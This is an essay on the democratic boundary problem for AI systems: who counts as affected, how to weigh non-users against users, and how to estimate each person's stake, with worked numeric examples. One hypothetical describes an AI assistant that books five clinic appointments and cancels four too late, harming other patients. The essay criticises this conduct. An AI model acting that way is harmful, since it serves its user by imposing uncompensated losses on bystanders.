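Five people, A, B, C, D and E, disagree about whom a decision affects. A and B think it affects only the two of them, while C, D and E think it affects all five. They agree to settle this by a majority vote of whoever is listed as affected at the time.

| Starting list | Votes for a list of two | Votes for a list of five | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 2 | 0 | Stays at two |
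| A, B, C | 2 | 1 | Shrinks to two |
| A, C, D | 1 | 2 | Grows to five |
| A, B, C, D | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| A, B, C, D, E | 2 | 3 | Stays at five |

If the list starts with only A and B, it stays at two however often they vote, and if it starts with all five, it stays at five. Both lists pass their own test, so passing doesn't show that a list is right. Whoever writes the starting list decides the result, even if everyone votes honestly and the count is accurate.

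The example doesn't show who is correct. If C, D and E have something at stake, starting with two people unfairly excludes them. If they don't, starting with five people lets three unaffected people outvote two affected ones on every later question. The votes are the same in both cases, so they provide no evidence about who is affected.

It would help to let C make a claim from outside the list and have someone other than A and B judge it. Requiring a two-thirds majority or even unanimity makes no difference when the list starts with A and B, because they agree. Nor does weighting votes by stake if only listed people get a weight, since C, D and E then count for zero.

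Whelan saw the same thing happening in whole countries. In a chapter of Bowman's collection *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory* (2022), Goodin quotes him admitting that even a community with faultless democratic procedures owes its results partly to earlier, "inescapably undemocratic" choices about who belonged. Goodin's own example is Britain after 1832, when middle-class men who had just won the vote were in no hurry to extend it to workers.

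### Including everyone and letting the weights sort it out

Brighouse and Fleurbaey avoid listing the affected people in advance, because the proportionality principle determines both who is included and how much weight each person gets. A planner starts with everybody, estimates what each person has at stake, and derives the list from those estimates.

Weighting people in proportion to their stakes is the most attractive answer for an AI system that already computes weights. It makes Goodin's conclusion much less alarming, because a person in another country can be included in a decision about the bus timetable with a weight too small to matter. Borderline cases also become less important, because a small mistake about a small stake changes a person's power only slightly, whereas with equal votes a mistake about whether someone crosses the threshold changes it from nothing to a full vote.

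Small mistakes can still add up across a large population. Suppose a decision puts 50 points at stake for each of 200 people, a total of 10,000, and nothing at stake for 100 million others. If the planner's model gives each of the others a stake of 0.001 instead of zero, their stakes total 100,000 points and outweigh those of the 200 people by ten to one. The planner can round very small stakes down to zero, but choosing the cut-off means deciding again who counts as affected.

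The regress also remains in a different form. In the example of the five people, A and B would now say that C's stake is zero, C would say it is 5, and someone would have to choose a number. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's method combines two questions into one, which is progress, but it gives a lot of power to whoever estimates the stakes. That person also has to look for stakes among people who haven't asked for anything. An estimate that covers only registered users gives everyone else a stake of zero by default.

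### Giving a say to those who are bound

The all-subjected principle is supposed to produce a shorter and more definite list. Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, explains that being "subject" to a government usually means having to obey a whole set of laws under threat of coercion. This shapes a person's life and carries a risk of domination, and a say in the laws gives some protection. The idea has a long history in campaigns for the vote. Lagerspetz cites Olympe de Gouges, who argued during the French Revolution that if women could be sent to the scaffold, they should also be able to enter the Legislative Assembly.

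The all-subjected principle avoids the circularity, because people usually know which laws bind them before anyone proposes a new one. But it may include almost as many people as the all-affected principle. Miller reports Goodin's objection from 2016 that states now criminalise terrorism and drug trafficking wherever they occur, which makes almost everyone on earth formally subject to the laws of several states. Miller answers that a law someone has never heard of, against something they will never do, doesn't shape their life. This is plausible, but if subjection has to make a real difference to someone's life, the all-subjected principle starts to look like the all-affected principle with a high threshold for how much someone must be affected.

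Including only the people a law binds also leaves out people with large stakes. Goodin's example is a fishing quota that binds only a country's own fishermen but affects everyone who fishes the same waters. Arrhenius mentions the Danes, who aren't bound by Swedish law but would still like a say about a nuclear plant just across the water from Copenhagen. Lagerspetz objects that the principle also includes people with almost no stake. As an academic with little property, he can neither obey nor break many of the Finnish laws that bind him.

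Whom the principle includes depends on who runs the AI system. When a public agency uses a model to decide benefit claims, the claimants are plainly subject to its decisions, so the principle gives them a strong claim to a say. When a company sells an admissions assistant, nobody has to use it or follow its advice, so the principle would exclude nearly everyone, including the low-income students who lose the grant information. The principle also gives no guidance on weights, since a person is either bound by a decision or not. An agency could use subjection to decide who gets a vote and stakes to decide how much each vote counts.

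Miller prefers the all-subjected principle to its rival but doesn't think either is enough. Both are rules for choosing who should take part once it is known where the decisions apply and which issues they cover. Sometimes it is better to change where the decisions apply or what they cover. If a state's criminal law reaches people abroad who have no vote, Miller would rather the state stop making such laws than give those people the vote. AI developers often have a similar choice. The navigation company could consult the residents of every street in the city, or it could stop sending through traffic down residential streets.

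### A say, or only consideration

Miller's other objection to the all-affected principle is that having an interest in a decision doesn't always entitle someone to help make it. Job candidates have a great deal at stake, but nobody thinks they should sit on the selection committee. Employees of firms bidding for a government contract may have their livelihoods at stake, but they shouldn't choose the winner. In most cases, he thinks, people can rightly demand only that decision-makers give their interests due consideration.

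This objection is a reason to keep two lists, one of everyone whose welfare the system should count and one of everyone who gets a vote. The first can be very long, because being on it takes none of a person's time and the planner can estimate effects for whole groups. The second can be shorter. If an employer uses a model to screen applicants, the model's design should take the applicants' interests into account. They may well deserve a say on general rules, such as whether the model can use gaps in a CV, but they shouldn't vote on who gets the job.

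Owen reaches a similar position, arguing that the usual reasons for the all-affected principle support a duty to justify decisions to the people affected, but don't by themselves support a right to vote. He would give affected people a vote only on whether to set up a political community. Once it exists, those subject to it should govern it. A city could follow the same sequence with a benefits model. Everyone the model might affect, including taxpayers and the staff it would replace, would help decide whether to adopt it, and claimants would then have the main say over how it operates. *Who Should Decide?* (2024) likewise holds that neither principle gives one answer that suits every case.

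### A provisional list, and someone to hear challenges

A list of affected people doesn't have to be right at the start if people can correct it. Perry, in *Boundaries of Political Communities and the All-Affected Principle*, argues that boundaries should stay open to revision through a procedure separate from ordinary voting. Current voters can't decide whether non-voters get a vote, because that decision affects the non-voters. He starts from a scheme by Stuart White, in which a petition with enough signatures triggers a citizens' assembly that decides what, if anything, to put to a referendum.

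Perry accepts that constant re-examination can hold up other business, as happened when arguments over Brexit dominated British politics for a long time. He wants challenges to be possible but infrequent, like elections. A developer could similarly review its list once a year and whenever it makes a major change, and hear urgent claims in between.

People can only challenge being left off the list if they know they are affected. A job applicant who never learns that a model rejected her CV won't sign a petition about it. White's scheme also begins with signatures from citizens, so someone has already decided who can sign. For an AI system, anyone should therefore be able to bring a challenge, including organisations acting for people who don't know they are affected. Challenges can also come too late. If an applicant wins her place on the list after the developer has settled the screening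 rule, she can influence only the next version.

Someone also has to judge the challenges. If A and B judge C's claim, they will reject it. An outside body, such as a court, a regulator or an independent panel, avoids this problem, but Miller notes that if that body must also be democratic, the question of who belongs to it starts the regress again. Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson argue that a resigning monarch can write fair voting rules. If they are right, the body only needs to be competent at judging effects and have nothing to gain from the answer, even if it wasn't chosen democratically. Whoever appoints it can still influence every later decision, as the starting list did for the five people. Publishing the body's reasons and limiting its members' terms would reduce that influence but not remove it.

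### The developer's first list

The developer usually writes the starting list of who is affected, often without meaning to. The list may be whoever has an account, whoever answered a survey or whoever a contractor hired to rate answers. In a chapter in Bowman's collection, Goodin explains why states made a comparable choice. People who lived near one another used to affect one another more often and more deeply than they affected strangers, so territory was a good proxy for being affected. Territory became a worse proxy as people's actions began to have effects at a distance. Having an account is a good proxy for being affected by a spell-checker, which mostly affects the person typing, but a poor one for a CV-screening model, because the account belongs to the employer rather than the applicants.

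Like A and B, the developer has an interest in the answer, because every added group costs money to consult and may object to the product. A fair starting list should include too many people rather than too few. When people are weighted by how much is at stake for them, wrongly including a few does little damage, while a wrongly excluded group may never get the chance to point out the mistake.

A developer can ask a language model to draft the list of affected people. This takes little effort and may bring up groups that nobody on the team had thought of. But the developer still writes the system description and the set of options that the model works from. If the description of the admissions assistant mentions only students who use it, the model may overlook the applicants who compete with them. The model will also answer in categories, such as "low-income students", which may not separate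 people with large stakes from people with small ones. And a model that the developer has trained and prompted isn't independent, so its draft shouldn't settle a dispute between the developer and someone who was left out.

When a model is asked several times who is affected, keeping every group that appears in any draft is safer than keeping only the groups that appear in all of them. If each draft had a 30% chance of missing a certain group and the misses were independent, three drafts would all miss it only 2.7% of the time. Drafts from one model are unlikely to be independent, though, because whatever made the model omit a group once is still there the next time. Descriptions written by different people, including critics of the product, should help more than repeated runs of the same prompt.

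Even if the developer correctly lists who is affected, the people who turn up to vote may not match the list. If low-income students make up 20% of those affected but only 2 of the 50 voters, they have 4% of the votes before any weighting. The developer can multiply their votes to restore their share, but then two people represent all the low-income students, and the result changes a lot if one of them has unusual views. If none turn up, weighting can't help, and the developer would have to find some low-income students, or someone who can credibly represent them, before collecting any votes.

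## Deciding whether non-users count

A developer who lists non-users among the people an AI system affects still has to decide whether a stranger's loss counts as much as a user's gain, less, or not at all. This question is hard to avoid with AI assistants, because companies sell them as serving whoever gives the instructions.

### Direct and social alignment

In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) call an AI system *directly aligned* if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of its effects on anyone else. They call it *socially aligned* if its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. The difference lies in what economists call *externalities*, which are effects, such as pollution from a factory, on people who neither agreed to them nor were compensated.

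One of their examples is Mark, who builds a recommendation model to keep people on a social network and finds that it increases political polarization. If this bothers him, direct alignment has failed, because he gave the system a goal that left out something he cared about. If he doesn't mind, the system is doing what he wants and only social alignment has failed. A directly aligned system therefore protects outsiders only as far as its operator cares about them.

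Suppose a patient asks her assistant to get her to a specialist as soon as possible. The assistant books appointments at five clinics, keeps the earliest, and cancels the other four too late for anyone else to use them. To use invented numbers, she gains 10 points of welfare, while four other patients wait longer and lose 4 points each. The assistant has served its user well but lowered total welfare by 6 points.

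If every patient has such an assistant and the effects stay the same size, each patient gains 10 points from her own assistant and loses an average of 16 to other people's, which leaves her 6 points worse off on average. She would still want her own assistant to keep overbooking, because if it stopped, she would lose the 10 points without reducing the harm from the other assistants. Users as a group can therefore benefit from a rule that protects non-users.

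A socially aligned system can still harm some outsiders. Korinek and Balwit would accept one that displaces some jobs if it creates enough value elsewhere. If seeing the specialist early were worth 20 points to the patient, overbooking would raise the total by 4.

They don't expect anyone to know how society ranks every option, so in practice they call a system socially aligned if it never contradicts a choice on which society generally agrees. If people agree that operators should be free to make a choice, such as how to design a product, operators can make it. This test protects non-users from harms that nearly everyone condemns. It gives less protection to a small group that loses a lot while everyone else is indifferent, because there may be no general agreement about the choice.

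### The case for counting non-users fully

The proportionality principle gives people power over a decision according to their stakes in it. Being a customer is not itself a stake, so a loss counts equally whether or not the person who suffers it has an account.

Non-users also have fewer ways to protect themselves. A user who dislikes her assistant can switch to another, but a patient who waits longer because of someone else's assistant has no such option and may never learn the reason. Competition between developers therefore rewards them for pleasing users, but not for avoiding harm to anyone else. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) predicts significant social costs as companies act on their already strong incentives to optimise models for sales, votes and attention. The people who read the resulting sales pitches and campaign messages are often non-users, since the seller or the candidate operates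 the model.

Counting only users would also favour people who can pay. If the admissions assistant became too expensive for low-income students, they would no longer count, even if its effect on competition for college places mattered more to them than to anyone else.

These arguments are about welfare, but others support giving non-users a say. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) holds that people have a right to contribute to discussions about technologies that profoundly affect them. It adds that including them should produce better principles, because no individual knows the whole truth.

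*A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (Wielinga and Buijsman, 2024) argues that better results are an incomplete justification for listening to affected people. If experts could get equally good results without listening to anyone, this justification would give them no reason to listen. The paper argues that developers should hear affected people because this is part of treating them as equals and not dominating them. It draws on the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who thought a just society lets people help determine the conditions under which they act.

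This supports giving non-users a say over general rules, but not in every conversation, since an assistant can't consult four unknown patients before it books an appointment. The assistant can still give their welfare full weight each time.

### The case for favouring users

Much of what people ask an assistant concerns nobody else. Under the proportionality principle, a user should have the final word on what she eats or which novel she reads. Non-users have nothing at stake in these decisions, so giving her the final word isn't favouritism.

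Consent is a weaker reason to favour users than it first appears. A user can knowingly accept a risk to her own savings, and an assistant should usually respect that. But the four patients in the example didn't agree to anything. Respect for consent supports letting a user take risks herself, but it also counts against imposing risks on people who haven't agreed to them.

A better reason is that an assistant works for someone. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the concept of an AI assistant allows some partiality towards the user. A woman who asks for advice about leaving her husband needs an adviser who is on her side, even though her husband also has a lot at stake. Lawyers are similarly partial to their clients, but the other side usually has a lawyer too, and a judge restrains both. An assistant that negotiates with someone who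 has no assistant has less excuse for ignoring that person's interests.

Another reason to defer to the user is that she can be held responsible for her instructions, in court if necessary. She also usually knows more about the situation than the assistant does, and an assistant that overrules her may be relying on a poor guess about people it has never heard from. But holding users responsible works only if someone can trace the harm back to them, and patients who wait an extra week are unlikely to find out who overbooked.

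Two internet standards bodies put users first, but their rules mainly protect users from those who make the technology, so they offer little support for putting users ahead of bystanders. *Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the Internet Architecture Board, which oversees internet protocols, directs that decisions about those protocols favour end users where interests conflict. The World Wide Web Consortium's design principles rank users above web page authors and browser makers.

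The case for favoring the user also depends on who the user is. An employer that screens CVs with a model is the user, but that is no reason to count the employer's convenience for more than an applicant's livelihood.

### Claims that limit what users can ask for

A developer could express partiality as a number k between 0 and 1 and have the system multiply every non-user's gains and losses by it. Non-users don't count if k is 0 and count fully if k is 1. In the appointment example, the assistant overbooks if 10 is greater than 16k, that is, if k is below 0.625.

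Weighting non-users' interests by a number, k, works badly on its own when the harm is serious. If k is 0.1, a 10-point gain for the user outweighs any loss of less than 100 points to a stranger. Even if k is 1, many small gains can add up to justify a severe harm to one person. Alternatively, users could direct the system while non-users have claims that limit what it may do. A patient could ask an assistant to get the earliest appointment, but it would refuse to read another patient's messages or lie to the receptionist.

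Gabriel and colleagues defend a version of this view. They describe alignment as a relationship between an AI system, its user, its developer and society, in which the system should not disproportionately favour one party at another's expense. On this account, an assistant is misaligned if it helps its user dominate other people or unduly restricts its user for a collective goal such as national security. They also think assistants should respect rights, including aspects of privacy, and not simply weigh them against a user's gain.

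Gabriel and colleagues think that what counts as "disproportionate" should depend on principles with the right kind of public support, which developers might find through democratic deliberation, among other methods. The word here doesn't mean out of proportion to people's stakes. *A Matter of Principle?* (Gabriel 2025), which presents an account developed with Geoff Keeling, objects to aligning AI simply with human intentions, or with the aim of being helpful, honest and harmless. It argues that neither approach gives enough guidance when a system affects several parties, or takes seriously the need to justify the system to the people it affects. It proposes aligning AI with principles that come out of fair processes. This gives non-users standing, because developers owe the justification to everyone affected, not only to customers.

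*The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* adopts the philosopher John Broome's idea that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength, and argues for some randomness in algorithmic decisions. For example, if two people want the last place on a course and one has a claim three times as strong, a lottery could give them chances of 75% and 25%. This gives the weaker claim some weight, but may lower total welfare because the weaker claim would sometimes win.

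For a general-purpose assistant, limits are more practical than weights because the assistant can follow them without estimating every non-user's loss. Developers can put these limits in their models' written instructions. But limits can miss harms that are individually too small to violate anyone's rights. A million late cancellations of medical appointments could clog a health system, even though each one does little harm. Developers should therefore consider the combined effects of all users' requests when setting the rules, and count non-users' losses fully. Users can then direct their own assistants within those rules.

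### How often developers involve non-users

*Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compares official advice with what developers do. It draws on 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, a survey of 130 people who work on AI systems, and interviews with ten of them. Of the 130 people surveyed, 32% expected the system they described to affect non-users, but only 11% said that affected non-users were involved in its development. Similarly, 28% expected it to affect the general public, and 4% said the public was involved. Typical end users were involved according to 58%.

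Of the 42 participants (32%) who expected their system to affect non-users, 6 (14%) reported involving non-users and 36 reported no involvement. Among the other 88 participants, 8 (9%) reported involving them. The 11% who reported involving non-users therefore include people outside the 32% who expected an effect.

Kallina and colleagues go too far in concluding that expecting an effect on a group made no difference to whether developers involved it. The gap between 14% and 9% was not statistically significant, but only 14 participants reported involving affected non-users at all, so the survey could easily have missed a real difference. Oddly, eight of those 14 hadn't said their system would affect non-users, which suggests that some people interpreted the categories loosely.

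The sample has other limits. The researchers recruited 99 of the 130 people through Prolific, a platform for finding research participants, and the rest through their own online networks. Most participants were men living in Europe, and 78% had worked on AI systems for three years or less, so some may not have known what their colleagues were doing. Participants also knew the study was about involving stakeholders, which probably attracted people interested in the subject. Kallina and colleagues suspect practice elsewhere is even weaker.

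The interviews help explain the low numbers. Nearly all interviewees said that management, at their own company or a customer's, set a system's objective. None had worked out an objective together with the system's intended users or affected non-users. When outsiders did take part, they mostly tested prototypes or checked how easy the system was to use, after the main decisions had been made. The motives for involving people were mostly commercial, and only 11% of survey participants said they did so to give agency to those affected.

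The survey shows that few developers gave non-users a say. Even a food-donation project that set out to give affected people votes left out the clients who ate the food. But developers can take people's interests into account without involving them, so the survey doesn't show that 89% of developers ignored non-users' welfare.

In regulated industries, 17% of participants involved non-users who were affected, compared with 5% in other industries. This difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, but it fits Kallina and colleagues' view that companies respond to legal pressure.

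### What the law gives affected non-users

The GDPR, Europe's data protection law, protects people whose personal data an organisation processes, whether or not they are its customers. Korinek and Balwit mention its rights to access information and to be forgotten. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Where it allows such decisions, people can usually ask for human review and contest the result.

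The EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people subject to certain decisions that rely on a high-risk AI system, a category that includes many systems used in hiring, education and public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A rejected job applicant could then ask the employer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

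The Act originally set this right to start on August 2, 2026. *The National Law Review* reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems. For the kinds of system the right covers, those duties now start on December 2, 2027, so applicants may be unable to rely on the right before then.

These rights mostly belong to people who are the subject of a decision or whose data a system uses. They are therefore closer to the all-subjected principle than to the all-affected principle. A rejected applicant may get an explanation, but a patient who waits longer because of someone else's AI assistant can't ask for one, because no decision was made about them.

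Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, also consider rights to explanation and contestation too narrow, because these rights mainly let individuals clarify or correct a system's outputs. They propose a "Right to AI" that would give affected people influence over a system's objectives, its data and the risks it may take, through bodies such as local AI councils.

Wielinga and Buijsman describe an experiment that supports the idea that explanations aren't enough. In 2019, Lee and colleagues told participants how an algorithm divided goods among them, but this didn't make the algorithm seem fairer. It did seem fairer when participants could discuss and change the division, even though 80% of the groups left it unchanged. Wielinga and Buijsman think this is because participants were heard, but acknowledge that participants may instead have discovered that the division was already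 good.

*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* puts less emphasis on involving people in training AI and more on holding AI accountable to those subject to its decisions. It argues that people usually accept decisions by unelected public health officials because democratic institutions oversee the officials, who can give reasons that others can challenge. Such accountability could protect many non-users without giving them all a vote, but challenges can be slow. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) records disputes over an Arkansas home-care algorithm and a Dutch system for childcare benefits. The first lasted seven years and the second eight, and both ended when the authorities abandoned the system.

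*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) suggests treating an AI agent's harm to a third party as a matter of product liability. This could bring compensation and make developers more careful, but it would not give anyone a say before the harm occurs.

### People who cannot speak for themselves

Legal rights and consultations are of little use to small children, people with severe cognitive disabilities or people who haven't been born yet. Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose trustees who would take over these people's share of power. A partly competent person would keep a corresponding part of her share. For example, if a teenager's stake entitled her to 10 votes and she counted as 60% competent, she would cast 6 and a trustee would cast 4. The trustee should be whoever is most likely to take correct account of her interests.

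Brighouse and Fleurbaey warn against using trustees too readily. They suspect that modern societies are too paternalistic towards people with milder cognitive disabilities, many of whom can judge their own interests. An AI developer should similarly ask disabled people directly where possible, instead of consulting only their carers.

On the main political issues, Brighouse and Fleurbaey would spread children's share of power across the whole electorate rather than give parents extra votes as trustees. They argue that parents are well placed to judge what their child needs now, but have no special insight into children's long-term political interests. A child can also have different trustees for different matters, as when teachers and other experts share power over education. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would spread future generations' share across the whole electorate too, because assuming that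 childless people don't care about the future would be insulting and might lead them to stop caring.

Dividing children's votes equally among adults doesn't change any result if the adults already have equal votes. If 100 adults have one vote each and split another 50 on behalf of children, each adult has 1.5 votes. Children benefit only if adults think about them when voting, and a developer can't assume that people paid to rate chatbot answers will do so.

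A named trustee can change the result, but the right one depends on the decision. Parents may be good trustees when a school chooses how a tutoring system should adapt to their child. They are less suitable when the decision is whether the system should report a teenager's private messages to them, because they have their own interest in the outcome. A children's rights organisation would be a better trustee in that case.

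Future people are harder to represent because there may be so many of them. If a decision puts 1 point at stake for each of a million living people and each of ten million future people, a trustee given the future people's full share of the votes would control 91% of the total. A developer could instead count future people's welfare when comparing the options, and give the trustee a right to raise objections and receive a reasoned answer.

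## Estimating how much each person is affected

Once a developer has decided whose interests count, it has to estimate a stake for each person or group of similar people. Angell and Huseby list the factors that determine a stake but set the details aside because their argument doesn't depend on them. The developer has to work out those details and also allow for probability, since most effects are uncertain at the time of the decision.

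### From a list of options to a stake

The developer starts by choosing which options to compare. Suppose a hospital can set its scheduling software either to give patients fixed appointments or to call them in at short notice when someone cancels. The hospital also needs a baseline, which is what would happen if it did neither. This may differ from what happens today. If two receptionists are about to retire, waiting times will grow anyway, and a comparison with today's waiting times would wrongly attribute that growth to the software. It is easiest to list the baseline as another option.

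The next step is to list the interests that the options affect, such as patients' health, income and time with their families. This requires deciding which interests count. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think that decision has to rest on a general theory of justice, because otherwise giving people power in proportion to their stakes will sometimes work against justice. A developer without a settled theory can at least publish its list and ask people what is missing.

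For each interest, the developer then estimates three things: its importance to the person (a), the size of the change, including how long it lasts (c), and the probability of that change if the hospital chooses the option (p). The stake is the size of the net effect, ignoring whether it is a gain or a loss:

stake = | a₁c₁p₁ + a₂c₂p₂ + … |

Suppose Rosa drives a bus and loses pay whenever she leaves a shift. Importance runs from 0 to 10 and changes run from −1 to 1. Compared with fixed appointments, short-notice calls have a 50% chance of getting her treated sooner (importance 10, change 0.2) and an 80% chance of costing her pay (importance 6, change −0.5). Multiplying probability, importance and change for each effect and adding the results gives 1 − 2.4 = −1.4, so her stake is 1.4 and fixed appointments are better for her. Tom is retired and has the same health needs but no pay to lose,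 so his stake is 1 and short-notice calls are better for him.

When a person's gains and losses nearly cancel out, a modest error can change which option is better for them. If faster treatment improved Rosa's health by 0.5 instead of 0.2, her stake would fall to 0.1 and short-notice calls would become slightly better for her. The formula also works only if interests don't interact. Losing a job and a home in the same month is probably worse than the two losses added together, so a developer should estimate such combinations as a single change.

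### Why stakes belong to pairs of options

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue for attaching stakes to pairs of options. If someone cares a lot about A versus B but hardly at all about B versus C, they say, giving her a medium stake in all three options misrepresents her in every comparison.

The admissions assistant shows how much this can matter. Suppose it can put the grant information at the top of an answer, put it at the bottom or drop it, with these invented scores:

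| | Top | Bottom | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 20 low-income students | 10 | 9.9 | 0 |
| Each of 80 high-income students | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Total for all 100 | 200 | 262 | 80 |

In the choice between top and bottom, each low-income student has 0.1 points at stake, for a total of 2, and each high-income student has 0.8, for a total of 64. If stakes determine the weights, bottom beats top by 64 to 2 and beats dropping the information by 198 to 16. Bottom, the option with the highest total welfare, therefore wins.

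Now suppose the developer gives each student one weight for all three options, equal to the gap between that student's best and worst scores. Each low-income student gets a weight of 10, and each high-income student gets a weight of 1. The low-income students then win every comparison by 200 to 80, including top versus bottom, where they have almost nothing at stake. The information goes to the top, and total welfare is 62 points lower.

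Brighouse and Fleurbaey admit that working through every pair of options can be tedious, and ten options make 45 pairs. But a developer that can score every option for a person on one scale needs only ten scores per person, because the person's stake in each pair is the difference between the two options' scores.

### Summarising several options in one number

Sometimes a developer can use only one number per person, for example because it knows roughly who is more affected but not how each person would score every option. In *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates*, Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang use the term *stakes function* for a rule that turns a person's scores into one number, the person's stake. The stake must not depend on which options the person prefers, so scores of (0, 1) and (1, 0) give the same stake.

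They mostly use three such functions. The *maximum* is the person's highest score, the *range* is the highest score minus the lowest, and the *sum* is the total of all the scores. They ask whether (1, 1, 0) or (1, 0, 0) reflects the higher stake. In the table, Ana has the first set of scores, Ben has the second, and Cleo likes all three options equally.

| | Ana (1, 1, 0) | Ben (1, 0, 0) | Cleo (1, 1, 1) |
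|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Range | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Ana and Ben have equal stakes when measured by the maximum or the range, but Ana's are twice as large when measured by the sum. This difference seems unjustified, because each of them is indifferent between one pair of options and has 1 point at stake in each of the other two pairs. The sum gives Ana more weight only because she would be happy with two of the options.

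The choice makes no difference to Cleo, but the maximum gives her as much weight as Ben, and the sum gives her three times as much. Only the range gives her zero weight. A developer can correct the maximum by subtracting each person's lowest score from all of that person's scores, which makes it the same as the range. With the same correction, the sum also gives Cleo zero weight, but it still favours Ana over Ben.

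The range is therefore the best of the three measures of a stake, but adding an option that would ruin one group increases that group's weight in the whole decision, even if the option has no chance of winning. Whoever writes the list of options can exploit this. Calculating a separate stake for each pair of options avoids this problem.

### A small risk to many people or a certain loss to a few

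Multiplying by probability gives an *expected* stake, which can differ greatly from a person's actual stake. Suppose one option exposes 1,000 patients to a 1% risk each of losing 100 points. Each has an expected stake of 1, for a total of 1,000. Under another option, 10 known patients would certainly lose 100 points each. The total is again 1,000, but each of these patients has a stake of 100.

Suppose votes are weighted by stake, and 1,000 people each have a stake of 1 while 10 people each have a stake of 100. If everyone votes and each group votes as a bloc, the two groups have equal power. In practice, the larger group can easily lose power. Rounding stakes below 2 down to zero would exclude all 1,000 of its members and none of the other 10. People with a stake of 1 also have less reason to take part than people with a stake of 100.

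If the risks are independent, about 10 of the 1,000 patients will lose 100 points each. They end up as badly off as the 10 known patients would have been, although each had only a hundredth of the weight. This seems fair if nobody could have known who they would be, because all 1,000 carried the same risk. It seems much less fair if a blood test could have identified them, because their stakes would then have been 100 and everyone else's zero. A developer should check whether it could easily find out who actually bears a risk before averaging that risk over a group.

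Expected stakes also do not show whether people would lose together. If a single software fault could harm all 1,000 patients, there is a 1% chance that everyone loses 100 points and a 99% chance that nobody loses anything. Each patient's expected stake is still 1, but the hospital might cope with 10 injured patients and be overwhelmed by 1,000. The developer should therefore record size and probability separately and multiply them only at the end.

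### Asking people directly

The simplest way to estimate how much people are affected is to ask them. Rosa knows better than the hospital how much a lost shift matters to her, but she may not know how often the software would call her in or how much sooner she would get treatment. Brighouse and Fleurbaey suggest that well-designed deliberation can correct wrong beliefs about consequences. A developer can check for such beliefs by asking people how much they would be affected, both before and after they learn what the options involve. If the answers change a lot, the first ones mostly reflected people's assumptions.

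It is harder to estimate how much is at stake for people who have adapted to bad circumstances. Brighouse and Fleurbaey mention women who expressly support decisions that confirm their own domination, and leave open what the right democratic response is. When people in plainly worse conditions report no more at stake than people in better ones, this is a warning sign of adaptation but not proof, since they may value other things.

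In self-reports, people may also use the same 0-to-10 scale differently, and anyone who knows that high answers get more weight has a reason to exaggerate.

### Asking what people would give up

People can also show how much something matters to them by what they would give up for it. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised language models, asked participants for the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each of four models, from $0 to $10. It used the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, in which a person names a maximum and the researcher then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than the maximum, the person buys at the drawn price, so they gain nothing by naming a false maximum. The purchase in *PRISM-X* was hypothetical, which weakens the incentive to answer truthfully. The $10 limit also prevented participants from reporting higher values.

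Willingness to pay mismeasures how much people are affected mainly because it depends on ability to pay. A low-income student might offer $20 for grant information that decides whether she can go to college, while a rich student offers $200 for a nicer layout. A sign of this error is that offers for the same benefit rise with income. Asking people to give up time instead of money helps, but it understates how much people with little spare time are affected.

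The amounts people offer to pay can also vary too little with the size of an effect. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) describes how economists check such answers when nobody knows the true value. Fewer people should accept as the price rises, and a larger benefit should be worth at least as much as a smaller one it contains. The paper reproduces averages from a 2023 survey of US households about river quality. Households would pay about $316 a year for an improvement in their local watershed and $165 for the same improvement in a distant one. They would pay about $300 for the improvement across a region about 25 times larger that included their own watershed. The comparison is approximate because local watersheds vary in size, but households evidently offered no more for the much larger improvement. A developer who took such answers at face value would underestimate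 the difference between large and small effects.

### Using objective indicators

Income, diagnoses and distance from a road are harder to exaggerate than survey answers, and an organisation often has them on file. But they don't measure how much a change matters to the person. Angell and Huseby compare a billionaire who could lose a large sum on one of her many investments with a small group of poor people who could lose a site important to their traditional way of life. They think the poor people's interests may well be stronger, at least in total, because the strength of an interest doesn't necessarily depend on how much money is at stake.

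Indicators also hide differences between people in the same category. Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, analysed life satisfaction ratings, from 1 to 10, given by 93,901 people in 66 countries and territories. Average satisfaction rose by about 0.22 points for each step up a ten-step income scale, or about 2 points from bottom to top. People within a single income group typically differed from their group's average by about as much (a standard deviation of about 2 points). This spread was largest in the lowest income group, so income is the least accurate predictor of individual satisfaction among the poorest people.

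Life satisfaction measures how someone is doing overall, whereas a stake is how much a decision would change that. Still, an indicator such as income or diagnosis that is only weakly related to life satisfaction is unlikely to show precisely how a decision would affect each person. Developers can see the error when they follow up and find that people with the same income or diagnosis fared very differently.

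### Using impact assessments

Impact assessments usually describe groups and focus on harm. The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) define the severity of a human rights impact by its scale (how grave it is), its scope (how many people it affects) and how hard it is to remedy. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), voluntary guidance for assessing AI systems, uses the same three criteria, with probability estimated separately. Assessors using it also consider whether some groups would suffer the same harm more acutely or find it harder to recover.

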